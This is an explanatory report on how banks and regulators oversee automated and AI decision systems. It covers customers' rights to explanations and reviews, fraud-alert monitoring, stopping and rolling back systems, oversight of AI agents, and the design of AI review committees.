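Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. As with the directive, the right applies whether or not an employee took part in the decision. But Article 86 gives no right to a review, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little to the directive's Article 18 for consumer loans. It could matter more for mortgages, which the directive doesn't cover.

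It is doubtful whether customers can use Article 86 yet. The EU has not postponed the article itself, but it depends on the Act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and those rules don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

### Fines for unexplained refusals

German regulators have fined lenders for failing to explain automated refusals. In May 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. The bank's system had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income. The bank then refused to give comprehensible reasons, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*, on Berlin's city website.

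HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) describes a similar case in which Hamburg's authority imposed a larger fine. An unnamed financial company had automatically refused credit cards to several customers with good credit and did not adequately explain the decisions when they asked. The company accepted a fine of €492,000. The authority had reduced the amount considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its process.

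In both cases the applicants looked creditworthy. People with weaker records may assume they know why a lender refused them and never ask, so complaints probably reveal only some of the unexplained refusals. The fines penalise the failure to explain, whether or not the refusals were wrong, and don't give the customers a card or compensation.

### The American notice of refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, American lenders must normally notify an applicant of their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refused applicant is entitled to the specific reasons. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards.

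If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it. These rights depend on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a borrower refused over her rental history.

US federal law doesn't generally require anyone to reconsider the application. If her lender were American, Anna could learn that her card usage counted against her, find the missing limit in her bureau file and dispute it, but nobody would have to read her letter from the hospital.

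The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to algorithms. In 2022 it told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB added that lenders may not pick reasons from its sample checklist if those reasons don't fit the case.

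Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, although it described such withdrawals as "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from July 2026, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns notices of refusal.

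Suppose a model rejects an applicant mainly because of a sudden rise in cash withdrawals, and the lender ticks "insufficient income" as the closest item on its checklist. That reason is as inaccurate as it was before 2025, but the applicant can no longer cite a current circular in which the regulator directly addresses the problem.

### The Apple Card

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap. According to Heinemeier Hansson, customer service staff could not explain the difference and blamed the algorithm. After his posts spread, his wife's limit went up, but she still received no explanation for the original limit.

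The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. The bank could explain the decisions people had complained about by ordinary factors, such as income, debt and missed payments. Some couples had assumed that sharing their finances would give them equal credit limits, but the bank assessed each spouse's own credit record.

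The regulator still criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank had reasons on file that could have answered many of the complaints, but its front-line staff didn't have them or couldn't explain them. The staff who answer customers' calls therefore need to be able to see and understand the reasons for each decision. The case also shows that a badly explained decision can still be sound, though customers can hardly tell whether it is.

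### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado will give customers a right to request human review, which federal law doesn't. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The law applies when an automated system materially influences a refusal or other harmful decision in areas such as lending. The customer may correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", but the company must provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

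The strength of this right depends on when companies may decline a review. Colorado officials have now adopted rules on this, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The draft published in August included a presumption in favour of review when someone was severely and irreversibly denied a basic human need, as MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains. Under that test, someone refused an ordinary personal loan might struggle to insist on a review.

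The right to correct data is also restricted, because it doesn't cover scores or predictions. Someone in Anna's position could correct her credit limit but couldn't demand a score higher than 584. That seems sensible, since a score is an estimate, but a lender could argue that the 75% usage figure is an estimate too. The customer would do better to dispute the missing credit limit that led to that figure.

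The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have made such errors easier to spot. It would have required a company to disclose any score that was a main reason for a refusal and to identify the personal data behind it. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, argued that this requirement went beyond the department's legal authority.

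| Law | Reasons | Correction of data | Fresh decision by a person | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for fully automated decisions | Yes | Yes, if the bank relies on contract or consent | Compensation for harm from a breach |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Yes, if the assessment involves automated processing | Left to other rules | Yes, a review on request | Left to other rules |
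| US federal law | Yes, for credit refusals | Yes, for credit bureau records | No general right | Damages for some breaches |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | Yes, but not for scores | Yes, where commercially reasonable | No private lawsuits under this law |

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* points out that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Colorado law. A customer whose lender ignores her request can complain to the attorney general but can't sue under this law.

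### When a review is more than a rerun

If an employee runs the same data through the same model, Anna will get 584 again. A rerun with her correct credit limit is more useful and gives 596. But the model has no input for a hospital stay, so she needs a reviewer who considers new evidence to take it into account.

The bank has to give customers a way to send such evidence. It could add a free-text box to the review form and tell them what would help, such as proof of a temporary loss of income. Otherwise the reviewer will mostly see the same file and reach the same answer.

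Customers also have good reason to want a different reviewer, because people tend to defend their own decisions. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Colorado's proposed rules required a trained reviewer with authority to change the outcome. Where feasible, the reviewer also had to be independent of the original decision-maker, not that person's subordinate, and able to work without the system's help. That last condition guards against reviewers who just repeat the score, but the car-loan experiment suggests that hiding the score from them altogether would be a mistake. A reviewer could note what the new evidence changes before looking at the score, and then use both.

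The reviewer should be able to do more than approve or refuse the application. If Anna's letter explains the missed payments but £4,000 still looks too much for her income, the reviewer might offer £2,500. A reviewer who finds the missing limit also needs a way to report it.

A review also needs a deadline. An approval after three months does little good if Anna needs the money to replace a broken boiler. SIFMA supported the response times in Colorado's draft but opposed its requirements for a "stay", which normally means suspending a decision during a challenge. A stay matters much more to someone about to lose a bank account than to a refused borrower, who has no loan to keep.

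All this costs money. AFSA (2026), an American lenders' trade group, told Colorado officials that companies couldn't responsibly build a review function "in a matter of weeks" because they would need qualified staff, training, access to the original evidence and a way to track cases. AFSA was asking for more time and had an interest in stressing the difficulty. But the list is realistic, and a bank that claims to have set up reviews quickly and cheaply has probably left out part of it.

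### How often reviews change the outcome

Few lenders publish how often reviews overturn their decisions. One exception is an appeals process that Britain's largest banks set up in 2011 for small businesses they had refused credit. Russel Griggs, its independent reviewer, reported that the banks overturned about 40% of the refusals appealed in the first year. This figure may not carry over to automated consumer lending, because these were business loans and staff had made some of the original decisions, but it shows that reviews can change many outcomes.

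A 40% success rate on appeal doesn't show that 40% of all refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants, 100 of them appeal and 40 succeed. If only 2% of the 9,900 who did not appeal had cases as good as the successful ones, the appeals process missed another 198 people, about five times as many as it helped.

The reasons for the reversals are more useful to a bank than the reversal rate. Suppose 25 of the 40 customers who won a reversal sent new evidence, 10 had wrong data on file, and in the other 5 cases the reviewer weighed the same facts differently. The first group suggests that the application form should ask for more information. The second may point to a fault that affects other customers. The last 5 suggest that reviewers are applying a different standard from the lending rules, and the bank should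 find out which is right.

### Blocked payments and closed accounts

A fraud block needs a much faster review than a loan refusal. Under the EU's current Payment Services Directive, a bank that blocks a customer's card must tell the customer why, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. The bank may withhold the reasons if disclosing them would compromise security or break the law, and it must lift the block once those reasons no longer apply.

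The bank has good reason to keep some details secret, because a thief who knows exactly which pattern triggered a block can avoid it next time. But a phone call to ask the customer whether the payment was genuine is often enough to resolve the case.

A customer's confirmation that he authorised a blocked payment doesn't settle the matter when a fraudster has tricked him into making it. If he believes he is moving his savings to a "safe account", he will confirm that the payment is genuine. The reviewer should ask who told him to make it and whether anyone is coaching him on what to say. An employee who asks only whether he authorised the payment has confirmed his identity but hasn't really reviewed the block.

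Account closures are harder to explain because the bank may not be allowed to reveal that it suspects money laundering. Suppose a customer named Ben deposits £9,000 in cash after selling a van, and the bank decides to close his account. A reviewer can normally ask where the money came from without revealing whether the bank has reported him. If Ben sends the sale contract and the buyer's details, the bank may change its mind. But if the bank is concerned about a series of transfers from his cousin, Ben won't know that he needs to explain them. A fair reviewer would ask about each transaction that worries the bank, even if they can't tell him why.

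Colorado's law excludes activities relating to technology for fraud prevention, money-laundering controls and sanctions compliance, so Ben would probably have no right to a review under it. Account closures for other reasons can fall under the law, and "Bank ABC closed your checking account" is one of the examples in the August draft.

Banks shouldn't be able to use secrecy about suspected crime to avoid explaining ordinary commercial decisions, such as closing an account because it earns the bank too little. British rules now require banks to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when they close accounts opened since 28 April 2026, with exceptions that include suspected serious crime. In the United States, the CFPB has pledged to act against discriminatory closures, but Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* reports that this could test the limits of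 the agency's authority.

When a bank can't tell the customer its reasons, it can still show them to an outside reviewer. The Court of Justice chose this solution for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and an ombudsman or court could examine a closure in a similar way. Ben would still be at a disadvantage, because he couldn't answer evidence he hadn't seen. But the reviewer could check that the suspicion is based on facts about him and not, for example, about another customer with the same name.

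## Limiting or stopping a whole system

Referrals, overrides and customer reviews correct one case at a time, but a large system can make mistakes much faster than people can read them. Take one million card payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The bank's fraud system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, so it raises

1,000 × 90% + 999,000 × 1% = 10,890 alerts.

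Only about 8% of these alerts are fraud, because legitimate payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1. If the bank handled a million card payments a day, checking every alert for ten minutes would take 1,815 hours a day. That would require 227 investigators working eight-hour shifts, and they would spend more than nine-tenths of their time on honest customers.

More investigators wouldn't catch the 100 frauds that never raised an alert. They also wouldn't easily notice if the system began flagging twice as many honest payments, because each of them sees many false alarms either way. The bank needs controls on the system itself for those problems.

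### Who can use which control

Banks divide these powers in different ways, but this arrangement would be workable:

| Control | Who may use it | Signal | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on amount or customer type | Manager of the product | The system is new, or an error affects one group | Some people wait for a decision that others get at once |
| Threshold for referral | Owner of the model, within a range that risk staff set | Too many wrong outcomes on one side of the threshold | Delay for everyone the system refers |
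| Alarm for changed behaviour | Monitoring team, which must alert the manager on call | Alerts, refusals or complaints outside their normal range | Harm continues until somebody responds |
| Sampling after the event | Risk staff or internal audit | A fixed schedule, or a run of complaints | The errors have already reached customers |
| Return to the previous model | Manager on call | Trouble that starts soon after an update | The old model's mistakes come back |
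| Manual fallback | Head of operations | The system is down, or someone has stopped it | Long waits and less consistent decisions |
| System stop | Manager on call, acting alone | A measure crosses a preset limit, or serious harm has no known cause | Customers lose the service or its protection |

A limit on amount caps the size of each mistake but not the number of mistakes. An AI agent that may refund up to £50 without approval could pay out £500,000 overnight in 10,000 refunds, so the bank also needs a cap on the total per hour or per day. Limits by customer type work best when the bank knows which customers a fault affects, as with the card company that doesn't report credit limits.

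A threshold can make the fraud team's work manageable. Suppose the 1,000 alerts with the highest scores include 700 of the frauds. Investigators could check those alerts in 167 hours, while the bank texts the other 9,890 customers to ask whether the payment was theirs. This cuts the team's work by more than 90%. But catching the other 200 frauds now depends on customers' replies, and a customer who believes a fraudster's story will confirm the payment.

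### Noticing that something has changed

Suppose an update makes the system flag 3% of honest payments instead of 1%. The fault would show in the total number of alerts, even though each false alarm looks ordinary. The bank normally expects about 1,089 alerts per 100,000 payments, and the total would rarely exceed 1,200 by chance. With the fault, the system reaches 1,200 alerts after about 39,000 payments. At a steady million payments a day, that takes less than an hour, and the system will have wrongly flagged about 780 more payments than usual. Real payments also vary with weekends and sales, so a bank would have to adjust the 1,200-alert trigger for those.

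The same alarm would miss a fall in detection. If fraudsters find a new trick and the system catches only 60% of fraud, a batch of 100,000 payments produces 30 fewer alerts, which is within normal variation. The bank would probably find out from customers who report thefts.

Random checks afterwards are a poor way to find such rare errors. Among the 989,110 payments that raised no alert, only 100 are fraudulent, so a sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-ten chance of containing even one. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, the bank would have to check nearly 30,000 payments, which would take far longer than checking all the alerts. Sampling is much better at finding common errors, such as wrongful loan refusals.

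Somebody must also be able to act on an alarm. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has made a similar point about cyber security: an AI model can identify weaknesses, but the firm must be able to understand and respond to the findings.

### Going back or switching off

The manager on call shouldn't wait for certainty before returning to the previous model. Say the old model flags 1.5% of honest payments. If the update really has raised the rate from 1% to 3%, going back spares 1.5% of honest payments a false alarm. If the alarm was a fluke, going back disrupts an extra 0.5%. With a chance *p* that the fault is real, going back reduces false alarms on average when

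*p* × 1.5 > (1 − *p*) × 0.5,

which works out as *p* > 25%. A fuller calculation would include any extra fraud the old model misses, which would raise that figure somewhat.

Reverting to an earlier version can also make things worse if nobody has practised it. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, installed new software on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending out unwanted orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, staff then removed the new software from the other seven, which activated the old code there too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the emails weren't set up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

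Stopping a whole system affects different decisions differently. If the bank switches off its fraud system and lets all payments through, all 1,000 frauds succeed instead of 100, whereas blocking all payments stops 999,000 honest ones. A sensible bank would prepare a fallback between these extremes, such as a simple rule that declines large payments to unfamiliar shops, and would choose that rule well before it is needed.

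When a bank pauses a system that closes accounts, customers keep their accounts, and the main risk is that a criminal keeps one for a few more days. The bank can therefore stop this kind of system on weaker evidence than it would need if a pause did more harm. Pausing a lending system leaves applicants waiting, which is bearable for a day but not for a month.

AI agents are harder to stop safely because a stop may interrupt one halfway through a task. An agent moving a customer's direct debits to a new account might have cancelled half of them and set up none. Before anyone can safely stop an agent, the bank needs a record of each step and a way to finish or undo the work.

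One person should be able to stop a system, but restarting it should require the agreement of someone outside the business unit that profits from it. The bank shouldn't punish a manager for a stop that later looks unnecessary. If it does, managers will wait for proof while the harm continues.

### When nobody is left to take over

Stopping a system also fails if the bank has no other way to make the decisions. Few banks in the European Central Bank's workshops had an explicit fallback procedure.

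A bank that receives 400 loan applications a day and spends 12 minutes reviewing each by hand needs ten underwriters when its automated system is stopped. If it has kept only three, they can decide 120 applications a day, leaving 280 undecided. After five days, 1,400 people are waiting. Clearing that backlog would take the three underwriters almost 12 more working days, even if no new applications arrived. A manager who knows this will hesitate to stop the system, so the staff shortage weakens the control even before anyone uses it.

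The remaining underwriters also need to know how to work without the score. A lending rule such as "approve above 600" is useless without a score, and people who have handled only borderline cases for years may be out of practice with ordinary ones. Every few months, the bank could have them decide a small random sample of applications without the system, which would test both the written rules and the staff.

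Banks can misjudge how many people they still need. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union said calls were rising and managers were answering phones. The bank reversed the cuts within weeks and admitted its assessment had been wrong. It could do so because the staff were still there, which would not have been true a year later.

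A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the main system. If an outside company supplies both the current model and its replacement, one outage may disable both. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) identifies this dependence as a risk. *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, a briefing by the law firm TLT, advises firms to identify the AI providers they can't do without and to test whether their contingency plans would work if one of them failed.

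### The dispute over a person in every decision

Some financial regulators now doubt that keeping a person in each decision is a good way to control AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May 2026 executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. Overall accountability establishes who is responsible, but a bank still has to decide which actions a person should see before they happen.

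Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, deals with that question at length. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He describes a spectrum of autonomy with five roles for the person, which his examples from financial-crime work make easier to tell apart:

| Person's role | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | An analyst asks for a summary of a customer's file |
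| Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the person | An investigator and the AI build a case file together |
| Consultant | Recommends, with guidance from the person | The AI sorts alerts and proposes which to escalate |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | The AI drafts a suspicious activity report and an analyst approves it |
| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors | The AI pursues investigations and adapts how it detects crime |

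Mills thinks firms will automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and keep stronger controls on actions that involve large sums or materially affect a customer, so he doesn't expect every use to reach the last row. A person might approve an action in advance, supervise the work as it happens, or review only the exceptions.

The spectrum describes changes in people's work, not risk to customers. Mills points out that adding AI to an automatic loan assessment hardly changes anyone's role, because software already made the decision. Anna's refusal would therefore count as little or no increase in autonomy, even though nobody looked at her file. A bank that used the spectrum to decide where to add safeguards could easily overlook its oldest automated systems.

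#### AI agents already at work

The Bank of England and FCA survey for 2026 showed that British financial firms already use limits more than approvals for their AI agents. Mills adds that some firms have several agents working together on internal processes. He also warns that people apply the word "agentic" loosely, even to older rule-based software with little autonomy, so surveys may overstate how many firms use real agents.

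Agents can also work unattended for longer. Mills cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, on the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. In March 2024 these were tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and by February 2026 they were tasks that take a person 12 hours. Someone who approved every step of a 12-hour task would lose much of the benefit of using an agent, but might have to check a great deal of work at once if they approved only the result.

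Newer models may weaken some controls too. According to Mills, models increasingly change continuously rather than in occasional releases, and firms rely on other companies' components. A bank can easily return to the previous model if it has a dated copy. If a supplier updates the model every week, or the model keeps learning from new data, the bank may have no earlier version to restore unless it has arranged for one.

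### The case for approving each consequential act

A bank may be unable to recover a transfer to a fraudster, so the best time to check a transfer is before it leaves the bank. Someone who approves an account closure can also ask about facts that nobody thought of when setting the limits, such as Anna's hospital stay.

Limits can miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps. An agent might change a customer's phone number, reset the password and then send £400 to a new payee. Each step could be within the agent's limits, but together they are what a criminal would do to take over an account. A person who saw all three steps before the transfer went out might well stop it.

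Legal caution also encourages firms to seek approval. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) explains that if a firm can't tell who would bear the loss from a mistake by a customer's own AI agent, it will probably ask the customer to confirm each step. This reduces disputes about who authorised an action, but a tired customer who confirms everything gets little protection.

### The case for overseeing limits and results

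People who mostly confirm a system's output are prone to automation bias, so approving everything reduces the attention that makes their approval worthwhile. Mills says it "will not be enough" to claim that a person is in the loop. Firms have to specify what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, and how they record and escalate a challenge.

Someone watching totals can also see faults that don't show up in any single file, such as a sudden rise in refusals for one company's cardholders. But this works only if the bank measures the right results. Default rates don't reveal wrongful refusals, so a lender would also need to recheck samples of refusals.

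A rough calculation can help show which actions should require a reviewer's approval. Suppose a ten-minute review costs £5, an agent gets 2% of its actions wrong, and the reviewer catches half of those errors without adding any. Each review then prevents, on average, 1% of the harm an error would do. That is 25p for a fee refund that would do £25 of harm if wrong, and £20 for an account closure that would do £2,000. Review is therefore worth its cost when an error would do more than £500 of harm.

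The result depends on whose losses the bank counts. The customer may bear nearly all of the £2,000 loss through missed wages and late fees. A bank that counts only the £50 it spends handling the complaint would skip the review. This is the best reason for regulators to require approval for actions such as closing someone's only account. For small refunds and other actions that are easy to undo, limits and sampling are a better use of staff.

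If a bank chooses limits and sampling, significant decisions that nobody reviews legally count as solely automated, and the bank must give customers the safeguards that apply to such decisions.

### What the FCA has told British firms

According to a law firm's analysis in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the FCA doesn't plan to write AI-specific rules, and firms have found it hard to tell how the existing ones apply. In October 2026 the regulator responded with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), drawn from its supervision, its discussions with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems. The examples cover governance, accountability, the treatment of customers (including vulnerable ones) and operational resilience, which means keeping services running through a disruption. The law firm advises firms to compare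 each of their uses of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations.

In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained that the examples explain little about what the regulator expects. This lack of clarity matters because firms may soon face penalties. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* expect tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 companies.

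The FCA followed up in November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It reminded firms that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A bank therefore can't blame the agent or its supplier when nobody stopped a system. American banks have less guidance, since the latest US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI.

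## AI review committees: members, powers and procedure

A system stop limits the damage after a system has started to harm customers. An AI review committee can act earlier because its members read a proposal before launch, when changes are easier to make. But banks give similarly named committees very different powers, so anyone told that an ethics committee reviewed a system needs to know what effect an objection would have had.

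### Four kinds of committee

An advisory ethics panel gives its opinion on a proposed use of AI, but the business may go ahead even if the panel objects. An approval committee must agree before the launch. An escalation forum takes only proposals that other staff found too risky or couldn't agree on. A board committee consists of directors, who set limits on the risks the bank will take and question senior managers about them.

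| Body | Its usual question | If it objects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | How could the bank do this more responsibly? | The business can overrule it | Managers under pressure may ignore it |
| Approval committee | May this launch? | The launch waits or fails | Proposals queue up |
| Forum for escalated cases | What should the bank do about this difficult case? | Depends on its powers | It never sees a case that nobody escalates |
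| Board committee | Are managers keeping AI risk within limits? | Managers have to answer to the directors | Directors mostly see summaries |

One body can fit two rows, since a forum for escalated cases may have the power to refuse or only to advise.

Model validation is separate from committee review. Validators are specialists who didn't build the model and who check whether it works, for example by testing its predictions on new customers. A committee considers whether the bank should use the model in the proposed way. A model that accurately predicts which customers are too desperate to object to a higher overdraft fee could pass validation, but a committee should still stop the bank from using it to set fees. If a bank wants to find customers who are sliding into debt and offer them help, the purpose is good, but the model should fail validation if it identifies those customers barely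 better than chance.

*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), separates model review from model approval. A model reviewer examines the model's soundness and performance, and a model approver, which may be a committee, decides whether the bank can use it. The approver typically considers the reviewer's findings first. This order stops a committee from debating a model that doesn't work, but by the time the committee decides, the business may have worked on the project for a year and will be reluctant to accept a refusal. A short discussion of the model's purpose before anyone builds it would avoid much of this problem.

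Some value judgements are hidden in technical settings. The developers of a fraud model, for example, must decide how bad a wrongly blocked payment is compared with a missed fraud. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that firms should review such a setting as carefully as any other risk policy. A model that mainly avoids missed fraud may learn to decline some groups of customers much more often, even without data on who belongs to them. A validator who looks only at accuracy wouldn't notice this, so the committee should ask who chose the setting and why.

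### Members and their conflicts of interest

*Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* is a 2019 guide to these choices by Northeastern University and the consulting firm Accenture. It draws on committees in medicine and research, such as the review boards that must approve federally regulated American studies on human subjects before they begin. The guide isn't based on evidence about which AI committees work, because none had an established record at the time.

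The guide recommends that committees include technical, ethical and legal experts, people who know the field, and citizens who can represent the public. In a bank, the data scientist would explain what the model does and the lending expert would know how staff will actually use it. A lawyer can point out where the law is unclear, but a committee dominated by lawyers may end its review once it finds that a proposal is legal.

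Managers in the business unit that wants the model know the product and what each restriction would cost, so the committee needs to hear from them. They may also have targets that depend on the launch, so a sensible rule would let them present the proposal and answer questions but not vote.

Research committees in other fields often include at least one person from outside the organisation. A bank could appoint a debt adviser who has seen what happens to families after a lender cuts their credit. Outsiders don't depend on the bank for promotion, but they know less about its systems and usually have to promise confidentiality. A lone outsider among eight employees may also find it hard to press an objection. If the bank funds the charity the adviser works for, the adviser is less independent.

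Employees on the committee also need protection from retaliation. The Northeastern University guide suggests either banning retaliation or holding anonymous votes that one designated member reports. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior analyst to oppose the head of lending, but it also prevents anyone from later asking a particular member why they approved a harmful system. Banning retaliation and keeping a confidential record of each member's vote therefore seems better for a bank.

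The committee's chair and reporting line raise the same issue. If the committee reports to the executive responsible for expanding the use of AI, each refusal counts against that executive's targets. Reporting to the chief risk officer avoids that conflict, though risk staff may worry more about losses to the bank than about harm to customers. A right to take serious disagreements to a board committee would help under either arrangement.

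### Votes, vetoes and advice

The voting rule can matter as much as the membership. Suppose a proposal would harm customers in a way that is hard to spot, and each of five members has a 40% chance of noticing. If they notice independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

The chance that three or more members notice the problem is about 32%. If the committee needs three votes to refuse a proposal, it will approve most proposals of this kind unless the members who notice the problem persuade the others.

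Giving every member a veto would stop far more harmful proposals than a majority vote, but it would also block many harmless ones. If each of five members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless proposal, individual vetoes would block 41% of harmless proposals, while a majority vote would block fewer than 1%. As a compromise, a bank could let any member postpone a decision until the business has answered a question in writing, but require a majority to refuse a proposal.

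The 92% figure depends on members noticing different things. Five people from the same department are likely to miss the same things, so adding members helps much less. Mixed membership therefore has a practical benefit beyond making the committee look representative.

Quorum rules, which set how many members must be present, can undo the balance of a committee's membership. If a committee of nine needs five members for a quorum and decides by a simple majority of those present, three people can approve a proposal, and all three could come from the business. The bank can require the quorum to include someone from risk and someone who speaks for customers, so that both are present for every decision.

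An advisory body has less formal power, but ignoring it can still hurt a company. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, an American maker of police equipment, voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later Axon announced plans for such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board's influence came from its members' reputations outside the company and their freedom to speak publicly, which a panel of bank employees meeting in private does not have.

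Publishing decisions could give an internal panel some of that influence. The Northeastern University guide points out that openness about a committee's authority and results can build trust, but that deliberations need enough confidentiality to protect members. A bank could publish how many proposals its committee approved, changed and refused, with a few anonymised cases, and keep names and detailed discussions private. It would have to leave out some details of fraud controls. The guide also raises the question of whether members who disagree may write a dissenting report. They should be able to, because if the system later causes the harm they predicted, the bank will know it was warned.

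Members also need a standard to judge by. The guide's standards include whether an impartial citizen would think the organisation had considered the ethical implications properly, and whether the organisation could get the same benefits in a way that fits its values better, without much extra cost. The second is probably more useful in practice because it makes the committee look for alternatives, which a data scientist can often test within days.

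### What banks have disclosed

In an interview published by NatWest Group, a large British bank, the employee who runs its ethical AI programme said that every significant use of AI goes through an Ethical AI Impact Assessment, which a dedicated ethics team reviews. Uses that the bank considers high-risk, which it calls "edge cases", go to an AI and Data Ethics Panel. The panel questions the person responsible for the proposal and recommends ways to reduce the risks. It is therefore an advisory body for escalated cases.

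For each meeting, the bank picks panel members from a pool of specially trained employees. Each member speaks for one group: customers, colleagues, communities, shareholders and investors, or future generations. Someone therefore always has the job of asking about customers, which may make it easier to object. But that person still works for the bank and may never have missed a payment or lost an account. Changing the members for each meeting brings in more views and makes the panel harder to capture. It could also weaken the panel's memory of how it treated similar cases, which, according to the Northeastern University guide, is one of the main advantages of a standing committee.

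The interview doesn't include the number of cases, any examples of a use the panel changed, or whether the business must follow a recommendation, so an outsider can't judge the panel's influence from it. It is one employee's account, with a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the bank's views.

Other banks have published principles. HSBC has a set for the ethical use of data and AI, and DBS, Singapore's largest bank, asks whether a use of data is purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. Asking whether a use is unsurprising is a good test because customers can be upset by a legal use of their data that they never imagined. But outsiders can't tell from principles alone who has the authority to refuse a proposal or whether anyone has ever refused one.

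Singapore has more practical material. In March 2026 its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), released a toolkit developed with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The toolkit includes case studies from the participating institutions, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* explains. These show how firms organise the work, but firms that volunteer for such a project are probably better organised than most, and they have little reason to describe their failures.

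In US money management, a neighbouring industry, disclosure of AI governance appears patchy. Of 75 large firms that disclosed their use of AI in regulatory filings, Aldridge and Krawciw counted only 24 that reported a formal governance policy, though some of the others may have one and not mention it. They also report a LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals had no working governance framework for AI agents, but respondents chose to take part, so the poll is weak evidence about the industry.

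### An invented proposal from start to finish

The following proposal, the bank and all the figures are invented. The card department of a British bank wants to cut the credit limits of customers whose spending suggests they are heading for financial trouble. The idea has a real precedent. In 2008 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the card company CompuCredit of not telling customers that it might reduce their credit for using the card at places such as marriage counsellors.

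#### The intake form and risk rating

A product manager fills in a form stating the system's purpose, the data it needs, the customers it affects and the actions it takes without human involvement. For example, a proposed system might use a model that reads a year of card and current-account spending for 400,000 customers. Every month the model would estimate each customer's chance of defaulting within a year, and the system would lower the credit limit of anyone whose estimated chance was above 8%.

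The first run would cut 12,000 limits. The department expects 1,200 of those customers to default, and a lower limit would save £1,500 on each, or £1.8 million in total. The manager adds nothing on the form about the other 10,800, who would lose credit although they would have kept paying.

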